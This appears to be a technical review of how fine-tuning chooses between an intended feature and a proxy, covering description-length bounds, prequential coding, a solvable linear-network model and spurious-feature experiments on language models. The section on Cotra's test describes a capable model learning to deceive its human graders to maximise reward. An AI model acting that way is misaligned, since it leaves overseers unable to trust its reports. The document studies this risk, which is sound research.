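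Only 13 of the experiment's 1,000 training examples demonstrated refusing a harmful request. The fine-tuned model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. Thirteen examples may be enough to teach a model to refuse, but not enough to teach it whether to refuse based on harmful intent or on obviously harmful wording.

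### Ruling out rivals that fit

The Occam bound gives a number of examples large enough to rule out every inaccurate rule with a short description. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the standard proof. We fix a code before looking at the data, then consider all the rules with K-bit descriptions.

1. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. The chance that a bad rule gets n independent random examples right is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn).
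2. There are at most 2^K rules with K-bit descriptions. The chance that at least one bad rule survives is no more than the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most 2^K × e^(−εn).
3. Set this equal to δ, the acceptable chance of failure, and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every K-bit rule that fits all n examples has an error of at most

(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n

For a 50-bit rule, an error of 1% and 95% confidence, this requires about 3,765 examples. Each extra bit adds about 69. With K = 0 there is only one rule to test, which takes about 300 examples, close to the 299 needed for a 95% chance of seeing a disagreement between C and P in the two-weight example. Picking a feature from that example's list of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so about 993 examples are enough. Pretraining can therefore greatly reduce the number of examples needed if it puts an accurate rule on a short list.

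A rule that makes some mistakes in training needs many more examples for a similar guarantee. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves a version of the bound that divides δ, the acceptable chance of failure, unequally among the rules. If a rule's share halves with every extra bit in its description, the true error of a K-bit rule exceeds its training error on n examples by at most the square root of (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n). Keeping this gap below one percentage point for a 50-bit rule takes about 188,000 examples when δ is 0.05.

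Both bounds limit the error only on inputs from the same distribution as the training examples, which *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* describes as the most serious drawback of the basic theory. A riddle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrates the problem. An emerald is "grue" if it is green before January 1, 2030, and blue afterwards. Every emerald anyone has examined fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". If each rule takes 50 bits, 3,765 emeralds are enough to guarantee that both are at least 99% accurate, but only for emeralds examined before 2030. After that, one of the rules will be wrong about every emerald.

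If a proxy differs from the wanted concept only on inputs missing from the training data, as "grue" differs from "green", more examples of the same kind can't distinguish the two. In the coin example, even a million more gold coins wouldn't distinguish coins from gold round things.

The bound also doesn't help find a rule that fits. There are 19,600 parity rules like the one in the last section, with three relevant inputs out of 50. If the inputs are coin flips, any two of these rules disagree half the time, so 19 examples give a better than 95% chance that only the right one fits. But gradient descent may still need a very large number of steps to find it. If the basic assumptions of modern cryptography hold, some rules can't be learned by any algorithm in a reasonable time, however much data it has.

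### When a costlier solution wins

Evidence against a proxy doesn't guarantee that training will abandon it. In the two-part count of Marty and colleagues, the solution with the lowest total wins:

total cost = model bits + N × excess data bits

N is the number of training examples. The excess data bits are the average number of extra bits needed to encode each label because the model's predicted probabilities differ from the true ones. This number is the KL divergence between the two distributions, averaged over inputs.

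Suppose a robust rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than a proxy but saves 0.05 bits per training example. The robust rule has the lower total only after 2,000/0.05 = 40,000 examples. If pretraining reduces the difference in description length to 50 bits, it has the lower total after 1,000.

Finding evidence against the proxy takes far fewer examples than this. For a question with two possible answers, a proxy with well-calibrated confidence loses 0.05 bits per example if it is wrong about 0.56% of the time. At that rate, there is a 95% chance of at least one error within about 530 examples, and 40,000 examples would contain about 220 errors.

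Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining reduces the number of bits the robust rule requires, but they didn't test this. Pretraining can also reduce the number the proxy requires, and only the difference between the two affects the crossover. If pretraining cut the robust rule from 3,000 bits to 2,500 and the proxy from 1,000 to 10, the crossover would rise from 40,000 examples to 49,800.

### Prequential coding

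Applying the formula to a real network requires counting its model bits. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, used prequential coding, which avoids describing the weights. In this setup, a sender transmits the labels of a data set to a receiver who already has the inputs.

1. Both start with the same untrained network, training procedure and random seed.
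2. The sender encodes the first label using the network's predictions. A label to which the network gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
3. Both train their networks on the labels sent so far, which keeps the networks identical, and then repeat the process with the next label. As the predictions improve, the labels get cheaper.
4. At the end, the receiver can train the final network without having received a single weight.

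In practice, researchers send the labels in blocks and retrain the network after each block. For 60,000 handwritten digits, sending the labels without a model takes about 199,000 bits. Blier and Ollivier's best prequential code took 4,100 bits. Storing the weights of a comparable network at 32 bits each would take over 8.6 million bits.

The prequential code takes more bits to encode the labels than the final network would need, and the difference estimates the network's own description length. On a graph of the loss on each new example, this difference is the area between the curve and the final loss. A solution therefore has a short description under this code if the network can learn it from few examples, so description length is closely related to the number of examples needed.

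When a data set is small, bad early predictions can dominate the total code length. One of Blier and Ollivier's networks, trained on colour photos, predicted new labels better than uniform guessing after 1,000 examples, but its total code length was not shorter than uniform guessing's until 5,000.

### An experiment with coloured digits

Marty and colleagues used prequential coding to predict when networks would switch from one feature to another. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. They measured the code length for each feature by training networks on data in which they had shuffled all the other features. They then trained new networks on the original data with different numbers of examples.

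In the first scenario, the digit always gave the right answer, while its colour was easier to learn but right in only 75% of images. The theory predicts that networks will use colour when they have little data and the digit when they have more.

In the second scenario, 15% of the labels were wrong for the digit shown, so a network that used only the digit could be right at most 85% of the time. Colour was useless by itself because its meaning was reversed in half the images, but a column of pixels at the edge contained one of 100 patterns that showed which meaning applied. A network that memorized all the patterns could combine them with colour to predict every label. The theory predicts that networks will use the digit at intermediate data sizes and switch to the patterns at larger ones. More data can therefore make a network less robust, because the patterns it has memorized won't help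 it with images that contain new ones.

Across noise levels and numbers of patterns, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The main discrepancy was that the theory predicts sudden switches, while the networks changed gradually and used both features near the switching point.

This is good evidence that how quickly networks learn each feature separately predicts which one they use when several are available. It is weaker evidence about description length in general, because the number of bits came from the learning curves of similar networks. The experiment also doesn't fully separate sample count from step count. The batch size was always 64, so one pass took 10 steps with 640 examples and 1,000 steps with 64,000. Training stopped after several passes without enough improvement, so networks with more data probably also trained for more steps, which could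 explain some of the switch from colour to digit. All the networks started from random weights, so the experiment doesn't show how many examples a pretrained network would need before switching.

### Eliciting and teaching

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, adapt prequential coding to fine-tuning. Both copies of the network start from the pretrained weights, and each label's cost is the model's loss on it during the first pass through the data. The excess description length (EDL) is

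EDL = total loss in the first pass − n × final test loss

where n is the number of examples. Suppose the labels of 1,000 examples cost 600 bits in the first pass and the fine-tuned model has a test loss of 0.2 bits per example. The EDL is then 600 − 200 = 400 bits, which estimates how much the model absorbed from the data that helps it predict new examples. Later passes don't require the sender to transmit anything else, but they can increase the EDL by lowering the test loss. Random labels have an EDL of about zero, because memorizing them doesn't help with new ones.

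EDL depends on the optimizer and its settings. A learning rate that is too low raises EDL by increasing the loss during the first pass, even if the model eventually reaches the same test loss. So a high EDL can mean that the model needed many examples or that it learned slowly from each one.

Donoway and colleagues use EDL to distinguish between eliciting a capability that the model already has and teaching it a new one. The model's test score before fine-tuning can't be used to distinguish them, because it may be equally low in both cases. They expect the EDL per example to fall steadily as the data set grows if fine-tuning elicits a capability, since the first few examples produce most of the improvement, and to rise at first if it teaches a new one.

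They explain the rise with a model in which a task consists of separate concepts and the network learns each concept from its first example. With 100 equally common concepts, covering them all takes about 519 random examples on average. The EDL per example rises until about 179 examples, then falls as more of the examples repeat concepts the network has already learned.

Donoway and colleagues also preview experiments on language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. First teaching a model a related skill, such as multiplication in a different notation, turned a teaching task into an eliciting task and reduced the information needed by a factor of about 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* uses the same measure and reports that a few bits in a single example are often enough for a model to reach a large part of its maximum performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*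 limits the number of trainable weights instead of examples, and finds that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

A single example can have such a large effect because it can eliminate many possible rules at once. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" could all be correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?" A model that can give any of them only needs to learn which kind of response the trainer wants. If a model has 1,024 equally likely rules for answering and only one would produce the answer in the example, that answer removes 10 bits of uncertainty. Sending that answer also takes 10 bits, because the model gave it a probability of 1 in 1,024.

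This works best when answers are long enough to differ in many ways. On average, a yes-or-no answer can't provide more than 1 bit about the rule. It can also remove 10 bits of uncertainty if only one of the 1,024 rules predicts "yes" and the answer is "yes", but the answer will almost always be "no", which eliminates only that rule. The mutual information between a label and the rule (the average amount one reveals about the other) can never exceed the entropy of either, although Donoway and colleagues suggest it can be large even when the label has little entropy.

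Eliciting makes the strongest case that a model can need far fewer examples to use a capability it already has than to learn a new one. But an example on which the wanted concept and a proxy agree can't select between them, however many bits of uncertainty it removes. Neither EDL nor task complexity shows which of the two the model went on to use.

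## A solvable model of when fine-tuning reuses pretrained features

Nobody can calculate exactly which features a language model will use after fine-tuning, but a diagonal linear network is simple enough to make this possible. Anguita and colleagues derive an exact result for one that is pretrained and then fine-tuned. In their result, using a feature carries a penalty that depends on how heavily the network used that feature in pretraining.

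### The network and its two training stages

Each input coordinate is a feature, and the output is the sum of the features multiplied by their coefficients. An ordinary linear model would train the coefficients directly. Here each coefficient is built from four weights:

coefficient = v₊w₊ − v₋w₋

The hidden weights w₊ and w₋ connect the feature to two hidden units, and the output weights v₊ and v₋ (the readout) connect those units to the output. With a positive and a negative pathway, the coefficient can start at zero without getting stuck there.

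1. Pretraining starts with identical pathways, so every coefficient is zero. The absolute scale c is the sum w² + v² of the starting weights in one pathway. The relative scale λ describes how that sum is divided, from −1 (all in the output weight) to 1 (all in the hidden weight). Training continues until the network fits the pretraining data perfectly.
2. Anguita and colleagues then replace both hidden weights with their sum and set both output weights to a fixed number γ. The pathways cancel again, so the output returns to zero, but the hidden weights still carry information about pretraining.
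3. Fine-tuning trains all the weights on the new data until the network fits that perfectly too.

The correct answers come from two "teachers", linear functions that use only some of the features. The pretraining teacher uses 10% of the features, with coefficients of equal size and random sign. The fine-tuning teacher can use the same features, a subset of them, entirely new ones, or a mixture. In most of the analysis, the network has enough pretraining data to recover the pretraining teacher exactly.

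### The price of a feature

Theorem 4.1 states that, of all the coefficients that fit the fine-tuning data, training with infinitesimally small steps finds those with the smallest total penalty. A feature with a fine-tuned coefficient of z adds

q_k(z) = (√k/4) × [1 − √(1 + 4z²/k) + (2z/√k) arcsinh(2z/√k)]

to the total. The value of k differs between features. If b is the feature's coefficient after pretraining, then

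√k = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (b/c)²)) + 2γ²

*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) found this kind of penalty for networks whose two layers share their weights. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues, 2021) extended it to networks whose layers have separate weights. The theorem as printed by Anguita and colleagues ends in γ², but their proof and the formula of Azulay and colleagues both lead to 2γ².

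The penalty measures how hard training has to push a coefficient to get it to z.

1. Both pathways start fine-tuning with the same hidden weight h and output weight γ. Each step changes a weight in proportion to its partner in the pathway, so larger weights make the coefficient move faster.
2. Let r be the total push on the coefficient, which is the downward slope of the loss added up over training. The coefficient is then (√k/2) sinh(2r), where √k = 2(h² + γ²). The function sinh rises steadily at first and then exponentially.
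3. Getting the coefficient to z therefore takes a push of ½ arcsinh(2z/√k). Adding up this push over all the values from 0 to z gives q_k(z).
4. As in the nearest-solution theorem, the pushes on all the features together form a sum of multiples of the training inputs. For a penalty with this slope, that is the condition for the smallest total among all the solutions.

When z is small compared with √k, the penalty is close to z²/(2√k). A quadratic penalty favours solutions spread over many features, because two coefficients of ½ have half the total penalty of one coefficient of 1. When z is large compared with √k, the penalty is nearly proportional to the absolute value of z, apart from a slowly changing logarithm. Spreading the solution out then reduces the penalty little or not at all, and training favours sparse solutions, which use few features. Woodworth and colleagues show that moderately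 large starting weights are enough to get the quadratic penalty, but getting the sparse one can require exponentially small starting weights.

For example, when c = 0.01, λ = 0 and γ = 0, a feature with a pretrained coefficient of 1 has √k ≈ 2.02, while an unused feature has √k = 0.04. The penalty for a fine-tuned coefficient of 1 is then about 0.23 on the pretrained feature and 1.81 on the unused one, roughly eight times as large. This ratio falls as the task needs a larger coefficient, from almost 50 for a coefficient of 0.01 to less than 3 for a coefficient of 10, because the weights of a previously unused feature grow faster as they get larger.

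With γ = 3, the costs are about 0.025 and 0.028 (or 0.045 and 0.055 with the printed formula), so the advantage nearly disappears. The output weights are so large that the coefficients of both features change quickly, however pretraining changed the hidden weights.

### Four regimes

Anguita and colleagues describe the penalty with two numbers. The ℓ-order is the percentage by which a feature's penalty rises when its fine-tuned coefficient rises by 1%, which is 1 for an absolute-value penalty and 2 for a quadratic one. Pretraining dependence is the percentage change in the penalty when the pretrained coefficient rises by 1%, and it ranges from 0, where pretraining makes no difference, to −1. They call training "lazy" if the ℓ-order is near 2, as in the kernel regime, and "rich" if it is lower, as in feature learning.

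- In the **rich, pretraining-independent** regime, the penalty is close to the absolute value of z for every feature. Training looks for a few useful features and doesn't care whether they are old. This happens when γ = 0 and λ approaches −1.
- In the **lazy, pretraining-dependent** regime, the penalty is close to z² divided by the size of the pretrained coefficient. Training spreads the work over the old features and favours those with large coefficients. This happens when γ = 0, c is close to 0 and λ is close to 1.
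- In the **lazy, pretraining-independent** regime, the penalty is close to z² for every feature, so training favours neither old features nor sparse solutions. This happens when c or γ is very large.
- The **rich, pretraining-dependent** regime lies between these extremes, and training favours a small subset of the old features.

The table gives the penalty for a fine-tuned coefficient of 1 in four settings. The last two columns are for the old feature, whose pretrained coefficient is 1. Penalties are comparable only within a row, because multiplying every penalty by the same number wouldn't change which solution has the lowest penalty.

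| c | λ | γ | Cost, old feature | Cost, unused feature | Ratio | ℓ-order | Pretraining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 1.81 | 7.8 | 1.89 | −0.88 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | 0 | 2.15 | 4.11 | 1.9 | 1.23 | −0.23 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 1.97 | −0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 3 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 1.1 | 2.00 | −0.10 |

No setting combines an ℓ-order of 1 with a pretraining dependence of −1, because their sum is always between 1 and 2. An old feature has a low penalty because its √k is large, but a large √k also makes that penalty quadratic. A network can therefore be strongly biased toward old features or toward using few features, but not both.

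The first two rows give different results when a new feature fits the data better than an old one. Suppose there is one training example, with a target of 1. If both features are equally active, the old one supplies 98% of the output in both rows. If the new feature is twice as active, the old one supplies 90% when λ = 0 but only 30% when λ = −0.99.

In this example, pretraining with λ = −0.99 leaves the old feature with hidden weights of about 0.75 and −0.65. They nearly cancel when the reset adds them together, leaving 0.10. Anguita and colleagues instead explain the effect of λ by saying that a negative value keeps the hidden weights small during pretraining, so the reset removes most of what the network learned. That can't be the main reason here, because neither weight is small. Real fine-tuning has no step that adds weights together, so experiments are needed to establish whether λ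 matters in ordinary networks.

The regime with the lowest error depends on the task. The researchers predict the error with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that reduces a problem with many features to one about a single typical feature. The method isn't fully rigorous, so they also trained networks with 5,000 features. Of the settings they compared, the one closest to the rich, pretraining-independent regime did best when the two tasks shared no features. The lazy, pretraining-dependent regime did best when the tasks used the same features, and the rich, pretraining-dependent regime did best when the new task used only some of the old ones. If pretraining had too little data to recover its teacher, a negative λ could help even when the tasks used the same features, because it let the network correct the features it had learned.

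### Lippl and Lindsey's earlier result

Lippl and Lindsey (2023) described the fourth regime in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* and called it nested feature selection. They assumed that pretraining starts with weights near zero and balanced layers. When γ is also zero, the ℓ-order and pretraining dependence add up to exactly 1, which they call a conservation law. Anguita and colleagues show that the sum can be higher with other starting weights. It is 1.90 in the last row of the table, where the network has lost most of its bias toward old features without gaining one toward sparse solutions.

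Lippl and Lindsey also tested whether fine-tuning can combine old features with new ones. Each task used 40 of 1,000 features, and the two tasks had 20 or 30 in common. Fine-tuned networks needed fewer examples than networks trained from scratch and did better than networks in which only the output weights could change. They therefore benefited from the old features without being limited to them.

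For networks with ReLU units, Lippl and Lindsey calculated the penalty for the solution with the smallest change in the weights, and assumed that gradient descent behaves similarly. Features in these networks can change direction, so fine-tuning can adapt an old feature that only resembles the one the new task needs. In their tests, adapting old features helped when the old and new features had a cosine similarity of 0.9, but not if the new task needed a much smaller coefficient than pretraining had.

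### Tests on deeper networks

Anguita and colleagues pretrained a ResNet, a standard image classifier, on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it to distinguish the other two. They imitated a negative λ by shrinking the starting weights of every stage but the last. This improved accuracy after fine-tuning, although the order of the settings wasn't always consistent. Larger starting weights throughout the network reduced accuracy, as the theory predicts, and a smaller readout improved it at intermediate numbers of examples. Shrinking the early layers also helped with Adam, though slightly less.

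They also looked for signs of the rich, pretraining-dependent regime inside the network. After fine-tuning, the last layer's activity varied along fewer directions than before, and nearly all of these came from pretraining. These results fit the theory well, but the experiment didn't control how many features the two tasks shared, so it can't test the predictions about overlap.

Lippl and Lindsey found the same pattern in a ResNet after multiplying all its pretrained weights by a number below 1, which also improved accuracy. A vision transformer showed the pattern without rescaling, and making its weights larger or smaller hurt its performance. The best scale therefore depends on the architecture, which the theory of two-layer networks can't predict.

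To control overlap more closely, Anguita and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic, as in the grokking experiments. They pretrained it on addition and multiplication with moduli (the numbers to divide by) of 33, 145 and 194, then fine-tuned it on addition with one of nine moduli. Three were the same as before, three were new but shared prime factors with the old ones (55, for example, shares 5 with 145 and 11 with 33), and three had only new prime factors. The last group was noticeably harder, as expected if the network reuses features tied to prime factors. Smaller starting weights in the embedding, the transformer's first layer, generally reduced the error.

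### What the model leaves out

The features of a diagonal linear network are its inputs, so pretraining can only change how heavily the network uses each one. The network can't build a nonlinear concept out of several inputs, as a language model has to. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) gives a theory for very wide nonlinear networks that can learn features during both pretraining and fine-tuning. In the linear case that they solve fully, unlimited pretraining data never makes fine-tuning worse than training from scratch. Limited pretraining data can make it worse, because the network also learns features from noise. They also report similar results for polynomial tasks and images.

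The reset is another simplification. With it, the size of a pretrained coefficient matters but its sign doesn't. Declèves and colleagues derive a penalty without a reset, for layers that are almost perfectly balanced, and that penalty depends on the pretrained coefficient's sign but not its size. The penalty for reversing the sign is twice the penalty for giving a new feature a coefficient of the same size.

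The theorem also assumes a fixed set of correct answers, so it doesn't cover reinforcement learning. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed language models' features much less than supervised fine-tuning did. The neural tangent kernel also stayed mostly constant during reinforcement learning in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the only model where the paper measured it. These results suggest that reinforcement learning reuses features in a lazy regime, but they don't provide a penalty that would predict which features it reuses.

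Nothing in the model makes the wanted concept easier to learn than an old proxy. Two features with equal pretrained coefficients have the same k, so only the fine-tuning data can separate them. Suppose the concept C and the proxy P both have pretrained coefficients of 1, with activations of 1 and 3 as in the two-weight example. With c = 0.01, λ = 0 and γ = 0, P supplies about 90% of the output after fine-tuning. C would supply half only if its pretrained coefficient were about nine times P's.

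## Which feature fine-tuning uses when two features fit the data

For a diagonal linear network, a formula predicts how much fine-tuning will rely on each feature. For a language model, researchers have to find out by experiment. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, outlined one test in the *Appendices* to an essay on the blog Cold Takes:

1. Show that a pretrained model has some capability, such as recognizing the colour red.
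2. Describe a reinforcement learning procedure that ought to favour using it, such as rewarding the model whenever it approaches a red object.
3. Predict that the model will do some other particular thing instead, such as approaching purple objects.
4. Show that the prediction was right.

Cotra expects a very capable model trained on human feedback to learn to do whatever earns the most reward, even if that means deceiving the people who grade it. In Cotra's view, anyone who expects otherwise is claiming to know a specific way gradient descent falls short, and should be able to predict other cases where it does. Many correct predictions of such cases, across different domains, would probably change Cotra's mind a lot.

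The existing experiments mostly test an easier case than Cotra's example, in which a model that approaches purple objects misses out on reward. In most of them, the rival feature fits the training data as well as the wanted one, or nearly as well, and researchers then test the model on inputs where the two features lead to different outputs.

### Tests on current models

Nobody seems to have repeated the basic two-feature experiment on current language models. The closest test is in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026), which used 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights. They took 70 relations that pretrained models already represent, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then fine-tuned each model to give the right animal for some of the places,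 without mentioning continents, and tested whether a model that had learned to say "crab" for Paris would also say it for Munich.

A model can fit this training data by memorizing an animal for each place or by reusing what it learned about continents in pretraining. Every model fit its training examples perfectly, but some relations carried over to new places much better than others. To predict which, Mehri and Schütze measured how accurately a linear classifier could read the original answer (Europe) from the pretrained model's representation of the place. Across the 70 relations, this accuracy correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with the fine-tuned model's accuracy on new places, depending on the model. How well the pretrained model could produce the original answer was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.63 to 0.74.

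This is fairly close to what Cotra asked for. A model can output some facts that it doesn't use when training rewards their use, and a measurement made before training predicts which ones. The measurement also helps predict the model's mistakes. If the model outputs "zebra" for Munich, it has in effect placed Munich in Asia. The linear classifier's top three guesses accounted for 21.5% of such errors, compared with 8.8% when Mehri and Schütze shuffled the wrong answers.

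However, the alternative to reuse here is memorization, so the result supports the claim that models reuse old features, but not that they reuse the intended one. Linear readability also doesn't match any single one of the five measures. The classifier learned from a limited number of places, so its accuracy depends partly on sample count. It also received only the 16 directions in which the representations varied most, which favours relations that the network represents strongly, as parameter distance does.

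Other recent papers study cases where features compete by accident. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, all fine-tuned on the same example answers. Models of every size had picked up accidental patterns in the data, such as giving shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian, or skipping the introductory sentence when a request contained the phrase "Write a Python function". The smallest model was affected most consistently, but there was no other obvious trend with size. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), fine-tuning on factually defensible text about a narrow range of topics shifted models' answers on many topics that never appeared in training, even though a rule confined to the original topics would also have fit the data.

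These results show that the problem persists in larger models, but they don't show which measure of how easily gradient descent learns a solution describes it. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tries to predict such side effects before any training. In one test on a model with 32 billion weights, its method predicted that an unintended behaviour would appear 23.2% of the time, but the actual rate after fine-tuning was 63.4%. The method correctly predicted the direction of the change, while simple checks of the data's keywords or meaning predicted no change.

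### Having a feature and preferring it

The experiments that test two features against each other date from 2019 to 2023 and used models that are very small by current standards. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether more pretraining changes which feature a model uses. They pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on roughly 30 billion.

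Each fine-tuning task was to sort sentences into two classes, and two rules fit the training data. One rule used a linguistic feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the other used a surface feature, such as whether the sentence contains the word "the". Every training sentence had both features or neither, while every test sentence had exactly one. Four linguistic features and five surface features made 20 pairs. Warstadt and colleagues scored each run from 1, if the model always followed the linguistic rule, to −1, if it always followed the surface rule.

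A first test checked that the models had both features by fine-tuning them on data that only one rule fit. Nearly all the models passed, including most of those with little pretraining, though models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did badly on two of the linguistic features. Yet when both rules fit, every model except RoBERTa-base usually learned the surface rule, and even RoBERTa-base often did. The models therefore needed much more pretraining to prefer linguistic features than to learn them.

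To test how strong the preference was, Warstadt and colleagues replaced a small share of the 10,000 training sentences with ones that only the linguistic rule classified correctly.

| Words of pretraining | Separating examples at which the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 100, if ever |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
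| About 30 billion | About 0, with mixed results |

This experiment directly measures sample count, the number of examples needed to prefer one solution to its rival. It also confirms that a model can follow a rule that doesn't fit all the data. With 10 examples on which the two rules disagreed, a model pretrained on a billion words still usually followed the surface rule. Every run had the same number of steps, about 3,125, so step count can't explain the differences between models. Longer fine-tuning didn't help in pilot runs.

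The experiment can't show why the preference changed. More pretraining could have made the linguistic features stronger, shorter to describe or closer in parameter distance. Some of the models with less pretraining data were also smaller, because Warstadt and colleagues chose sizes that would avoid overfitting.

The choice of surface feature also mattered a lot. The models strongly preferred a rule based on capital letters to most linguistic rules, but they rarely used sentence length, even with no evidence against it. One short line of Python can count the words in a sentence, so a short description in a programming language evidently doesn't make RoBERTa likely to use a feature.

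### What extractability measures

A more general theory would predict which of any two features a model will use after fine-tuning. The leading candidate predictor is extractability, or how easily a simple classifier, called a probe, can read a feature from a model's internal representation.

A probe's accuracy can be misleading. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) demonstrated this with ELMo, an early language model. One probe predicted each word's part of speech. Another predicted random tags, assigned so that every occurrence of a given word got the same tag. ELMo can't have learned anything about the random tags in pretraining, so a good measure should give the real tags a better score. On ELMo's lowest layer, however, accuracy was 96.3% for the random tags and 93.7% for the real ones. With enough data, a large probe can memorize which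 tag goes with which word.

Voita and Titov propose counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations, and they calculate this in two ways.

- The online code is prequential coding applied to the probe, so a probe that learns from few examples gives a short code.
- The variational code sends the probe itself, followed by the labels. It treats the probe's weights as uncertain, so that weights which don't need to be precise cost little.

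The length of the variational code is

KL(β‖α) + the expected cost of the labels

where α is a distribution over the probe's weights agreed in advance and β is the distribution after training. The first term, a KL divergence, is the price of the probe. If both distributions are normal with equal variances, it reduces to the squared-distance formula given earlier.

Both codes took fewer bits for the real part-of-speech tags than for random tags. The online code took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones in the lowest layer, and 96 and 515 in the next layer up. The variational code gave similar figures. Voita and Titov conclude that learning from little data and needing only a small probe reflect the same property, which they call the strength of the regularity in the data.

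Extractability is therefore both a conditional description length and a sample count. Suppose a feature is either present or absent, and a network learns it abruptly after 100 examples. Each label takes about 1 bit to encode before that point and almost none afterwards, so the code is about 100 bits long. If the network instead learns the feature after 500 examples, the code is about 500 bits long.

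Like excess description length, extractability depends on the optimizer's settings. A correlation between extractability and the outcome of fine-tuning therefore can't show whether bits, examples or ease of training is responsible.

### Predicting the winner

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested whether extractability predicts which feature a model uses. They call the wanted feature the target and the proxy the spurious feature, and define relative extractability as

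code length of the proxy ÷ code length of the target

A ratio above 1 means the target is easier to extract. As the ratio rises, a model is predicted to need less evidence against the proxy before it relies on the target alone.

Lovering and colleagues built 20 pairs of features, each with a target and a proxy, and fine-tuned several models on about 2,000 sentences for each pair. In one pair, the target was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the proxy was whether the noun just before the verb is singular. Both hold in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman." Changing "wound" to "wounds" breaks the agreement but keeps the proxy. The share of sentences with the proxy but not the target ranged from none to half, and Lovering and colleagues recorded the smallest share at which the model performed almost perfectly.

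The prediction held for all the pretrained models. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the share of evidence needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. Relative extractability was usually a better predictor than either feature's code length alone. When the target was clearly easier to extract, models used it even if the proxy had matched it on every training example. When the target was much harder to extract, models relied on the proxy despite many counterexamples, even though BERT and T5 could learn every target perfectly well by itself. Gradient starvation may explain how the easier feature keeps models from using the harder one.

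Lovering and colleagues' result is somewhat less impressive than it first appears because of how they measured extractability. They trained the whole network to detect each feature, whereas Voita and Titov's probe used fixed representations. Lovering and colleagues were therefore predicting how a network fine-tunes on two features from how quickly the same network fine-tunes on each one separately, much as Marty and colleagues later did with coloured digits. This still helps anyone who wants to know in advance what a model will learn, but it is mainly evidence that one kind of sample count predicts another, and it doesn't explain what makes some features quick to learn.

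The code lengths also don't always make sense as description lengths. In a separate test on strings of numbers, the code for whether the first number equals the last took about 398 kilobits for 200,000 labels, twice as many as sending the labels without a model. Overfitting on the early blocks inflated the total, so for such a feature the measure reflects how badly training goes with little data more than the length of any rule.

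Lovering and colleagues note that they haven't shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. They suggest first training models on an intermediate task that makes a chosen feature more extractable, then checking whether the preference changes. This would be much stronger evidence than a correlation across pairs, which differ in many ways besides extractability.

### The same test under reward

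Cotra's test uses reinforcement learning, as does much of the training that matters in practice. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the design with rewards. GPT-2 continued the openings of film reviews and was rewarded for positive text if the prompt contained the target feature, and for negative text if it didn't. A separate network evaluated the tone.

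In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of 10. The target was a rating of at least 6, and the proxy was the word "review" after the rating. In another, the target was whether the first 11 tokens contained an even number of spaces, a feature chosen because GPT-2 can hardly detect it. Relative extractability ranged from 0.19 when this feature was the target to 5.64 when it was the proxy.

When the training prompts gave no evidence between the features, models earned more on prompts with only one feature if the target was relatively easy to extract. Harder targets needed more evidence against the proxy:

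| Target | Relative extractability | Share of separating prompts needed | Number out of 24,576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "film" instead of "movie" | 0.65 | 1% | About 250 |
| A rating of at least 6 | 0.57 | 5% | About 1,200 |
| An even number of spaces | 0.19 | 50% | About 12,300 |

This fits the pattern from supervised fine-tuning, but there is less evidence for it, from six tasks of this kind and four similar ones about toxic text. Cruz and colleagues also excluded runs that failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature, reasoning that these runs hadn't converged. The results therefore describe only successful training runs.

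Training never included prompts with the target but not the proxy, and the models' behaviour on these prompts was less clear. More evidence against the proxy improved this behaviour for the rating task but not for most of the others. A model may have learned to treat the three kinds of training prompt as separate cases, which would earn it full reward in training even if it didn't rely on the target in general.

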